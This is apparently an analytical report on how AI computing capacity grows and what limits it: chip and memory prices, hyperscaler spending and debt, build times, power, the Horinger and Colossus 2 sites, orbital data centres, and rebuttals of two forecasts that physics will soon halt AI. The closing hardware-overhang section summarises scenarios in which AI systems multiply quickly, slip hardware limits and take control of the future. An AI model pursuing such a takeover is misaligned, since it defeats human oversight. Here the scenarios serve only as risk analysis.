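Data to the end of 2025 show no floor under prices. Some prices rose in 2026, and SemiAnalysis reports that one-year rental contracts for H100s had gone up 40 percent from their low in October 2025. This looks like a shortage rather than a floor, because customers were paying more for a chip that came out in 2022 while Nvidia and SK hynix were earning some of the highest margins in the industry. The shortage may already be easing. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecasts that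 quarterly price rises for ordinary memory will shrink from 10–15 percent at the end of 2026 to 0–5 percent in the second half of 2027.

A 15 percent increase in server prices would cancel about four months of growth at 49 percent a year. The increase could be much larger for the Rubin generation. Tom's Hardware reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of $7.8 million for a rack of 72 Rubin chips, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack. At those prices, a Rubin rack would have to do nearly twice as much work as a GB300 rack to match its work per dollar.

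## Money, electricity and building time for data centres

Chip prices determine how much computation a dollar buys. The total amount of computation also depends on how much buyers spend and how soon they can switch the chips on. The data-centre build-out of 2025 and 2026 is the best test so far of which of these two limits growth in computation first.

### How fast capacity is growing

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Emberson bases this estimate on a trend in quarterly chip sales. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

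Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in volume. Epoch AI estimates that total installed capacity still tripled in 2025. If purchases keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too.

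The leading AI developers have grown faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI's computers could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose even more, about 17-fold, because the chips also improved. Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Developers can outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, but only until they have most of them.

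### Who pays for it

Fortune (2026) put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at just over $200 billion in 2024. Tom's Hardware put it at about $410 billion in 2025. The four companies plan to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026, and adding SpaceX, which now includes xAI, brings the total to $828 billion. The figures below are from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*.

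| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Negative |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | Negative |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | Negative |
| SpaceX | Up to $88 billion | Negative |

Free cash flow, the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending, turned negative sooner than expected at Alphabet and Meta. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of five firms (Oracle in place of SpaceX) up to March 2026 and found capital spending growing about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent. On those trends, free cash flow would have turned negative in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta. A single quarter is weak evidence because cash flow is seasonal, but at both companies the change came well ahead of the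 trend.

A company can report a healthy profit while its cash runs down, because its accounts spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. It can also raise more cash, as Alphabet did when it raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder. But once capital spending equals operating cash flow, three more years of growth at 70 percent a year for spending and 23 percent for cash flow would leave spending at 2.6 times cash flow. More than 60 cents of every dollar spent would then have to come from savings, lenders or shareholders. On 30 October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost over $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors were worried about AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from Intel.

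Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have also committed to about $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, according to a Bloomberg count cited in 凤凰网's *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026), a Chinese news report. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure of a year earlier. Meta accounts for more than $800 billion, slightly under half of which is rent on data centre leases that have not yet begun, payable over up to 30 years. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports a similar total from Morgan Stanley, which estimates that seven firms, including Nvidia, keep roughly $3 trillion in commitments off their balance sheets.

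Some of the $3 trillion in committed payments are due decades from now, and some, such as Alphabet's and Amazon's licence fees for content, have nothing to do with data centres, so the total is not a budget for the next year or two. The commitments still make a sudden collapse in spending less likely, because a tenant owes rent whether or not its computers are earning anything.

### If spending stops growing

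The computing capacity that firms buy each year grows by the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in price-performance. Price-performance has improved about 1.5-fold a year, so 3.3-fold growth in capacity bought requires spending to rise 2.2-fold. If spending rises by 70 percent, the capacity bought grows about 2.5-fold (1.7 × 1.5), which matches the growth in capacity additions since 2024.

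| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in capacity bought | Increase after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 3.3-fold | 390 times |
| 70 percent, the recent trend in capital spending | 2.5-fold | 110 times |
| 23 percent, the recent trend in operating cash flow | 1.8-fold | 21 times |
| 5 percent, roughly in line with the economy | 1.6-fold | 10 times |
| None | 1.5-fold | 8 times |

If spending levelled off, the computing power bought each year would therefore grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Growth in the installed total would slow more gradually, because each year's purchases would still be large compared with everything already in place. If the total had been growing 3.3-fold a year and no chips were retired, it would roughly double in the first flat year and grow 1.8-fold in the second. It would take about five years for its yearly growth to get close to 1.5-fold.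 By then the total would be 15 times its starting size, compared with 390 times if the old trend had continued.

Effective compute would be affected less. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even with no growth in investment, better chips and algorithms would cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The estimate assumes that algorithms keep improving at their past pace, but progress might slow because researchers need computation for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

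### What revenue and the economy allow

Investment in computing infrastructure made up 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent before the boom, according to Epoch AI. If this investment kept growing 70 percent a year while the economy grew 5 percent in cash terms, it would pass 10 percent of GDP in about four years and exceed the whole economy in about nine. Spending growth therefore has to fall towards the growth rate of the economy, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

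Revenue is likely to matter sooner. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the Memphis site cost $35.8 billion for 946 megawatts of computing equipment. At that rate, the $828 billion for the 2026 build-out would pay for about 22 gigawatts. A typical gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, so the build-out would need to bring in roughly $185 billion a year to cover its costs. This estimate is high because the $828 billion also covers warehouses, rockets and other things besides AI. But another year of building would add further annual costs.

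For comparison, OpenAI's revenue had passed $25 billion a year by February 2026 and Anthropic's $47 billion by May. The cloud companies have many other customers and use AI in their own products, so these two sums are only part of the income that the chips generate. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so it rose fivefold in five months. A few more years of growth at even a fraction of that rate would lift the cost ceiling far above today's.

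Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the same process for the whole economy: more capable AI raises output, and higher output pays for more computation and data. They also warn that shortages of power or capital, or slow economic growth, could limit the supply of computation. The process raises the ceiling only if customers pay for what AI produces before lenders become unwilling to wait for their returns.

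So far lenders have been willing to lend ahead of revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then under $9 billion, but investors still committed nearly $50 billion in debt, much of it before revenue jumped.

Most of this money goes through a company that exists only for the deal. It borrows $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the machines and, for $30 billion of the debt, also from Broadcom, which supplies the systems. The largest group of lenders with Broadcom's support accepted 5.75 percent interest, while the lenders without it, who are also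 repaid last, wanted 8.5 percent.

That difference is modest for a loan to a young company with a short record, and it supports Epoch AI's conclusion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. It is weaker evidence that financing would hold up in a downturn. Google has promised to cover part of the losses on the buildings if the tenant defaults, but its parent, Alphabet, is one of the companies now spending more cash than they generate. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, the borrowers and their guarantors would be in financial trouble at the same time.

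### Why larger clusters take longer

An economic model called GATE implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI right away, about 30 times what the five companies above plan to invest in 2026. Epoch AI calls the prediction dubious and says investors won't invest that much because they don't know what the returns will be. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

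Investors can limit their risk by building in steps. Suppose a company has a $10 billion cluster and considers one a thousand times larger. If it builds that cluster at once and the returns disappoint, it has wasted $10 trillion. If it first builds one ten times larger, it risks $100 billion and can stop there. Building in steps takes longer, because the company must build each cluster, train a model on it and sell the result before it knows whether to take the next step.

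Each step also takes longer than the last, since larger purchases run into slower parts of the supply chain:

| One developer's investment in computation | What it has to wait for | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre and its power plant | 2–3 years |
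| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to building time, though it says the figure could be as low as four months. It estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing hardware in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer building times would delay it to around 2035.

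A rough example shows the effect on growth. At 2.2-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes just under three years. If the next tenfold increase takes a year longer, growth falls to 1.8-fold a year, and if the one after that takes a year longer still, it falls to 1.6-fold. Growth slows even though money, physics and demand would permit faster growth. Training runs could avoid the slowdown for a year or two, because developers can move computation from other uses into training.

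Companies have since built and financed data centres faster than this argument suggested. Workers began clearing land for Colossus 2, next to an existing building, at the end of February 2025. The site had 239 megawatts of computing equipment running by October and 946 megawatts by June 2026. A project costing more than $30 billion therefore reached this capacity in under 16 months, while the table gives two to three years for building alone. Investors also paid for the next step before seeing results, as the debt for Anthropic shows. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

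The factory rows of the table may hold for longer. Owners can build a data centre in phases and start using the first building while the others are under construction, but a chip factory produces nothing useful until its machines are installed and tuned. AI Scientists, banks and governments can do little to shorten that wait.

ASML, the Dutch company that makes most of the critical chipmaking machines, takes 12 to 18 months to deliver them. The memory shortage of 2026 arose because demand exceeded what existing factories could produce.

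### Finding the power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* identified electricity as the hardest requirement to meet. It projected that the leading system in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors. The leading system in early 2025 needed 300 megawatts, so the projection implies that power demand will double about every 13 months. The power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, faster than projected.

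Builders have managed this partly by using other sources of power instead of waiting for a grid connection. For example, xAI powered Colossus 2 with gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval there sooner.

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres that could together draw 20.4 gigawatts including cooling, nearly twice New York City's peak demand, though they usually run at 60 to 80 percent of capacity. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and chips do 1.34 times as much work per watt each year, the power requirement grows almost 1.9-fold a year. After three years at that rate, these sites would require about 130 gigawatts. The largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, so electricity supply could well slow the build-out even if every developer has enough money.

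### Horinger and Colossus 2

China has plenty of energy but a shortage of chips, which helps separate the effects of energy and chip supply. Huawei runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its size from satellite images by counting the cooling units on and around each building and working out how much heat they could remove. They combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate what was inside.

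They concluded that Horinger has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The details below come from their work and from two Epoch AI sources, its page on Colossus 2 and *Huawei Horinger*.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2,100 W | 850 W |
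| Estimated capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |

The estimate for Horinger has a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000, so its share could be between 3 and 13 percent.

The gap is a factor of 14 because Colossus 2 has 5.6 times as much power for computing and its Nvidia chips do about 2.5 times as much with each watt. The second factor is plainly due to a difference in chip quality, which Cottier and Bye attribute to American export controls.

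Chip supply probably also explains most of the first part, even though it looks like an energy gap. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 0.76 times as well as an H100, so matching Colossus 2 would take almost 1.5 million of them. Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026, and Horinger had already taken about 11 percent of the stock. Huawei's main obstacle is memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028.

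Cheap electricity in China does little to offset the higher power use of Huawei's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that power in some Chinese regions had fallen to $56 per megawatt-hour (5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour) by 2025. At that price, electricity for one H100-equivalent at Horinger costs about $1,030 a year, compared with about $450 at Colossus 2 at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Huawei's chips would be cheaper to power only if electricity cost less than half as much in China as in America.

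The capital costs are weaker evidence. They imply $79,000 per H100-equivalent at Horinger and $32,000 at Colossus 2, but the figures for both sites equal almost exactly $38 million per megawatt at every stage of construction. Epoch AI seems to have applied one standard rate, in which case the difference in cost per H100-equivalent only reflects the difference in efficiency.

### Data centres in orbit

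Orbital data centres could run on sunlight, which carries about 1,360 watts per square metre above the atmosphere and is almost always available in a suitable orbit. Solar panels that convert a quarter of this into electricity would need about 3 square kilometres to supply a gigawatt. The satellites would also need radiators, because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A flat radiator at 27°C emits at most about 920 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so a gigawatt would require at least another 1.1 square kilometres.

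Sunlight is free for a data centre in orbit, but the equipment has to be launched. If the panels, radiators and computers weigh 20 kilograms per kilowatt, a gigawatt data centre would weigh 20,000 tonnes. The electricity for a gigawatt data centre on Earth costs roughly $590 million a year, or about $3 billion over five years.

| Launch price per kilogram | Cost of launching one gigawatt | Compared with five years of electricity on Earth |
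|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $30 billion | 10 times |
| $500 | $10 billion | 3.4 times |
| $150 | $3 billion | About equal |

A price of $1,500 is close to the lowest that launch companies advertised in the mid-2020s. Halving the weight would double the break-even price to $300, but the table leaves out the cost of making the satellites. The chips would cost at least as much as they do on the ground, and technicians couldn't easily replace any that failed. However, an orbital operator would save on land, buildings and cooling plant.

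A better argument for orbital data centres is speed, since a satellite needs no grid connection. If a gigawatt's worth of chips sat idle for a year waiting for power, the owner would lose most of the $8.5 billion it costs to own and run them. Avoiding that loss could justify a launch price of around $400 a kilogram, well above what the savings on electricity would justify. But the number of launches needed also limits how fast capacity can be added in orbit. A single gigawatt would take 200 launches of a rocket that lifts 100 tonnes, while xAI brought almost a gigawatt online in Memphis in under 16 months.

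## Two arguments that physics will stop AI soon

Slow construction can delay AI by years, but builders eventually overcome it. According to two recent arguments, physics will soon stop AI's growth. In the first, from December 2025, AI scaling had one or two more years. In the second, from April 2026, the planet had six and a half more years.

### Why computation might run out

The first argument comes from Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who developed widely used methods for storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues that we will not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can. He starts from the claim that computation is physical. A chip has to move pieces of data together before it can combine them. Smaller transistors make combining data much more efficient but help less with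 moving it, because the data still have to cross the chip.

For example, the small memories inside a processor, called caches, all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because signals have further to travel. Dettmers says it would be easy to make a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations per second, thousands of times as many as today's chips, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

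He then argues that chips have almost stopped improving. He says that performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He expects some further gains from better memory and packaging, but he expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

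Dettmers's last main premise is that linear progress needs exponential resources, so each equal step takes several times the resources of the one before. Resources gathered in one place interfere with each other, and new ideas in a field overlap with old ones. Better chips used to offset the rising cost. Without those improvements, he thinks scaling has "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. He applies the same rule to self-improving AI, which he argues would fill gaps in what people can do but would not quickly become far more capable than they are.

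He also compares chips with the human brain, which he thinks can't get bigger because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food for two larger brains. This is a limit on energy supply rather than computation. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while Colossus 2 has almost a gigawatt.

### The cost of moving data

Measurements support the claim that moving data takes more energy than computing with it. The figures below come from *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026), converted to energy per 16-bit number. A picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules.

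| Step | Energy (picojoules) | Compared with arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and one addition | 0.32 | 1 |
| Fetching the number from a small memory on the chip | 1.9 | 6 times |
| Fetching it from HBM2, an older kind of HBM | 88 | 270 times |
| Fetching it from ordinary memory (DDR3 or DDR4) | 325 | 1,000 times |

The gap between the energy needed to fetch data and the energy needed for arithmetic has also widened. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) estimates that fetching 64 bits from ordinary memory took 325 to 650 times as much energy as an arithmetic operation on 45-nanometre chips, and about 990 times as much on 7-nanometre chips. The ratio rose because the energy needed for arithmetic fell while the energy needed for a fetch did not.

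Dettmers overstates the physics when he writes that movement "scales quadratically with distance". The energy needed to charge a wire rises only in proportion to its length. The delay in a bare wire does rise with the square of its length, but designers reduce it by adding amplifiers along the wire.

The gap matters less the more times a chip uses each number it fetches. A model that is training or reading a prompt processes many tokens together, so it uses each of its weights (the stored numbers that make up the model) many times per fetch. When the model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time and has to fetch its weights again for each one. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) calculates that a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights uses 2.24 joules per token just to fetch them, and calls this an "insurmountable lower bound". By the figures in the table, the arithmetic would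 take about 0.002 joules.

But the figure of 2.24 joules per token assumes the server handles one user at a time. A server that writes answers for 100 people at once can fetch the weights once for all of them, which reduces the energy to about 0.02 joules per token. Using 4-bit weights would cut that by another three-quarters. The savings from sharing are limited because each user's conversation adds data that the others can't use.

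Designers can also shorten the distance that data travels. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) reports that sending data 161 millimetres across the CS-3, a wafer-sized chip made by Cerebras, took about 34,000 times less energy per byte than in an H100 system. The advantage holds only while the model fits on the wafer. Ma and Patterson point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) that language models soon outgrew such chips and that Cerebras had to add external memory.

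Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, still see memory as the main problem in running language models. They report that the speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, rose 17-fold. Their speed figure is for calculations with 64-bit numbers, which AI hardly uses. By their figures for high-bandwidth memory, a Blackwell chip can have about 2.5 times the bandwidth of an H100, which matches the rise in speed for 8-bit calculations. A Rubin chip can have 1.6 times the bandwidth of a Blackwell chip.

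So bandwidth has recently kept up, but HBM cost 35 percent more per gigabyte in 2025 than in 2023. Ma and Patterson propose several solutions, including stacks of flash memory with ten times the capacity of HBM, and processors placed next to the memory, which could provide two to five times the bandwidth per watt. Dettmers allows for better memory and packaging, but he seems to expect smaller gains from them than Ma and Patterson do.

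### Dettmers's forecasts and the events of 2026

The claim that performance per dollar peaked in 2018 doesn't fit the price data, since the GB300 does more than twice as much computation per dollar as the H100 of 2022. Dettmers is right that part of this gain came from using lower-precision numbers and will be hard to repeat, but the rest of the gain had other sources. The Rubin chip's computation per dollar will be a better test of the claim.

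AI models improved quickly throughout 2026, and Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. This counts against Dettmers's suggestion that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau. It is weaker evidence about scaling, because better training methods also contributed, and the two years he predicted don't end until December 2027. His own group showed how far methods can go without scale when it released a coding agent in January 2026 that it had developed on 32 chips and later 96.

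The cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, much faster than chips improved, so developers were already paying exponentially more. He is therefore wrong that developers used to pay roughly linear costs for linear progress because chips kept getting better, and the error matters for his forecast.

Suppose each tenfold increase in computation produces an equal step of progress. At the recent fivefold yearly growth in training computation, a step takes about 17 months. If spending levelled off and price-performance kept rising 1.5-fold a year, a step would take nearly six years. If chips stopped improving and spending grew 5 percent a year, it would take 47 years. Dettmers's rule is compatible with all three scenarios, and which one occurs depends on chip design and investors.

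### What critics replied

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, published a reply called "Yes, AGI Can Happen" a week later. Fu argues that leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and that running finished models often uses less than 10 percent (Together AI, *Research POV*, 2025). Fu adds that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, so they did not yet show the effect of newer and larger clusters.

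The training figure is the stronger evidence. Raising utilization from 20 to 40 percent would double the useful work from every chip, equivalent to about 21 months of price-performance growth at the recent rate. The figure for generating answers overstates the possible gain, because chips doing that work spend much of their time waiting for memory, the problem Dettmers describes, and better software can remove only some of the wait. Gains from higher utilization are also limited, because it cannot exceed 100 percent.

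Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, goes further, arguing on a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital (*Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*) that designing models, software and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would take almost seven doublings that don't interfere with one another, and Dettmers would expect them to overlap.

A reader commenting on *Why AGI Will Not Happen* objects that the essay covers only GPUs and ignores analogue hardware such as memristors, which store a value as electrical resistance and can compute with it in place. Such devices would avoid much of the time and energy spent moving data. Nobody yet sells them as a replacement for leading AI chips, but the objection is fair because the essay concludes that AGI will never happen.

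| Premise | Kind of limit | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data takes time and energy | Physical | True, but design can change the amount by a factor of thousands |
| Memory can't keep up with arithmetic | Technology and cost | True for decades; recently bandwidth kept pace at 8 bits, using more expensive memory |
| Chips have few large gains left | Technology | Plausible for shorter numbers, wrong about 2018 |
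| Equal steps need ever more resources | Economic | Plausible, but gives no date without a forecast of spending |
| Scaling has one or two years left | Cost | Open until December 2027 |

Dettmers calls further scaling "physically infeasible", but only his first premise is about physics, and it doesn't imply a date. Ho and colleagues' model allows ordinary silicon to become about 150 times as efficient at 16-bit precision. Dettmers's practical warning could still be right. If chips stop getting cheaper and lenders lose patience, growth will slow even if physics allows much more computation.

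### The 6.5-year countdown

The second argument starts from the fact that every joule a computer uses ends up as heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues that if computation keeps growing exponentially, the main bottleneck in the coming decades will be the Earth's ability to get rid of this heat, rather than data or capital. The planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. More efficient chips would delay the problem, but efficiency can't improve forever and demand could outgrow it.

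Greenhouse gases already cause the planet to absorb more energy than it radiates. The strongest form of the argument is that AI is adding heat to a system with little margin left, and that demand for AI can grow within months while power grids take decades to rebuild. The claim about heat doesn't include a growth rate or a date.

A month later, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, added the countdown. They take the Earth to be 0.3°C below 1.5°C of warming, which they treat as the point of irreversible ecological collapse. Warming the climate system by one degree takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules in their estimate, so the remaining margin is

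0.3 × 4.76 × 10²³ = 1.42 × 10²³ joules

The Earth currently gains 1.36 watts per square metre, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year over its whole surface. Dividing the margin by this rate gives 6.5 years.

The calculation holds the Earth's heat gain constant, and Zhu and Zhu describe the result as the path without AI's involvement. They acknowledge that carbon emissions are the main cause of the heat gain and that AI's heat is a minor factor for now. The countdown is therefore a rough forecast of global warming. The forecast is also too fast, because it implies warming of almost 0.5°C a decade, compared with 0.2 to 0.3°C in recent decades. One reason is that the calculation uses the heat capacity of the upper ocean, while some of the heat sinks into deeper water.

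### How much heat AI adds

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites International Energy Agency estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030. AI accounts for only part of this. The table converts these figures to average power and compares them with larger energy flows.

| | Power (watts) | Share of absorbed sunlight |
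|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2025 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1 part in 2.2 million |
| All data centres, 2030 (projected) | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 1 part in 1.1 million |
| All human energy use | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 1 part in 6,000 |
| The Earth's present heat gain | 6.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1 part in 170 |
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | All of it |

Data centres release about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ joules of heat a year. By Zhu and Zhu's arithmetic, removing all of it would extend the countdown by less than five hours. Removing the waste heat from all human activity would extend it by about ten weeks. In the near term, AI affects the climate mainly through the carbon dioxide from the power plants that supply it.

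Zhu and Zhu also describe a runaway case in which AI's growth shortens the countdown to four or five years. They don't calculate the power this would take, but their figures imply that reaching the limit in five years would require an extra 2.1 × 10¹⁴ watts on average from the first day, ten times humanity's energy use. Computing equipment that drew this much power would cost about 8 quadrillion dollars at Colossus 2's price per watt, or more than sixty years of the world's economic output.

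### Why solar power adds less heat

The amount of heat that electricity adds to the planet depends on its source. Uranium, fusion fuel, coal and gas hold energy that would otherwise stay stored, so using them adds heat. A typical nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so for each watt it delivers, it releases about two watts of heat at the plant, and the customer's equipment releases the delivered watt as heat too. A fusion plant that drove steam turbines would have much the same problem.

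Most of the sunlight that hits a solar panel would have warmed the ground anyway. The panel adds heat only if it reflects less light than the surface it covers. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give the extra heat as

extra heat = power used × (A − Aₛ) ÷ (1 − Aₛ)

where A is the share of sunlight that the planet reflects, about 0.3, and Aₛ is the share that the panel reflects. For a perfectly black panel, the extra heat is 0.3 watts for each watt used.

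This formula assumes that panels turn all the light they absorb into useful power. A real panel might convert 25 percent of sunlight and reflect 10 percent. It would add 0.4 watts of heat per watt of electricity on ground that reflects 20 percent of sunlight, and 1 watt on bright desert that reflects 35 percent. Both are well below the three watts from a nuclear plant. Zhu and Zhu go slightly too far in calling solar power "thermodynamically safe", but they are right to prefer it.

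### When heat would become the limit

The heat ceiling is a real physical limit. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so for small changes

warming ≈ (T ÷ 4) × (added heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)

where T is the average surface temperature, 288 kelvin. All of humanity's waste heat warms the planet by about 0.01°C. Warming it by 1°C would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts, some 30,000 times the power that data centres used in 2025. The formula is simple, but when Balbi and Lingam used their version of it to estimate local warming in industrial regions, they got 0.36°C, fairly close to the 0.44 to 0.54°C from climate simulations.

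The date depends almost entirely on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth in data centres' power use | Time until their heat warms the Earth by 1°C |
|---|---|
| 3 percent | 350 years |
| 15 percent | 74 years |
| 90 percent | 16 years |

The International Energy Agency's projection to 2030 is close to the middle row. The last row is roughly what AI data centres would need if computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year and chips improved at their recent pace.

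In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) use explicit growth rates for energy use to calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100°C, which they call the Kelvin limit. This would take 1,000 years at 1 percent annual growth and 67 years at 15 percent. As the blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out, people would be in danger long before the oceans boiled. Balbi and Lingam cite work suggesting that rapid warming of about 6°C might be enough for a global collapse of biodiversity. At 15 percent growth, waste heat would cause that much warming in about 42 years.

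But Nachtrieb and Smith apply the 15 percent growth rate to all human energy use from the first year. That rate comes from the recent growth of data centres, which use less than 0.3 percent of that energy. If only data centres grew this fast, they would take about 39 years to match humanity's present energy use, which would delay the boiling date from year 67 to about year 106.

Somebody would also have to pay for the growth. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts of electricity would cost nearly 900 trillion dollars a year, about seven times the world's economic output. The computing equipment would cost another 64 quadrillion dollars at Colossus 2's price per watt. If nuclear plants supplied the power, their waste heat would count towards the limit too, so a third of the equipment would be enough to reach it, but that would still cost more than 150 years of world output. Unless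 computing becomes vastly cheaper or AI makes the economy vastly larger, capital would therefore become the main bottleneck before heat does, contrary to what Zhu and Zhu expect.

More efficient chips would also allow more computation within the same heat limit. With a 150-fold improvement in efficiency, data centres could do 4.5 million times as much computation as in 2025 before their heat warmed the Earth by 1°C. Nachtrieb and Smith expect that rising electricity prices could make AI services less profitable and so slow construction long before the planet overheats.

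## Hardware overhang: what spare computing power depends on

Dettmers expects AI to run short of computing power, but writers on takeoff have more often worried that a great deal of it will already be available when the right software arrives. *Hardware overhang*, a page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. The number of such systems can then grow quickly from one to many. If the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI costs a great deal to run and stays rare.

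### From a 2010 talk to *Superintelligence*

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, used the term in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), which summarises a talk he gave with Carl Shulman. They argue that the outcome depends on whether hardware or software is holding AI back. If it is hardware, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough machine, so they will have little computing power left for extra copies, and further growth will have to wait for more chips. If it is software, chips will keep improving past the point where they could run a human-level AI, and whoever finds the software can run many copies at once, or a few very fast ones.

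Sandberg concluded that an early singularity would begin gradually and a late one would be sudden, and that it was hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth one. He thought software was probably the obstacle, because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without making computers nearly a billion times more intelligent.

The idea reached a wider audience in 2014, when Muehlhauser and Bostrom called it "computing overhang" in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. They gave it as one of two reasons why control of the future might suddenly pass to machines. The other was AI that improves itself. They wrote that with enough cheap computing power, AIs could soon outnumber people and might think thousands or millions of times faster.

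Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide by Katja Grace, gives the book's basic equation as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thought hardware might have low recalcitrance, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more. A later part of the guide, *Superintelligence 27*, summarises the book's case that faster hardware progress is probably bad. A larger overhang would leave people less time to respond and make it harder to limit how much hardware an AI could reach. It would also help small projects compete, and Bostrom expected them to be less careful about safety.

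### Three quantities under one name

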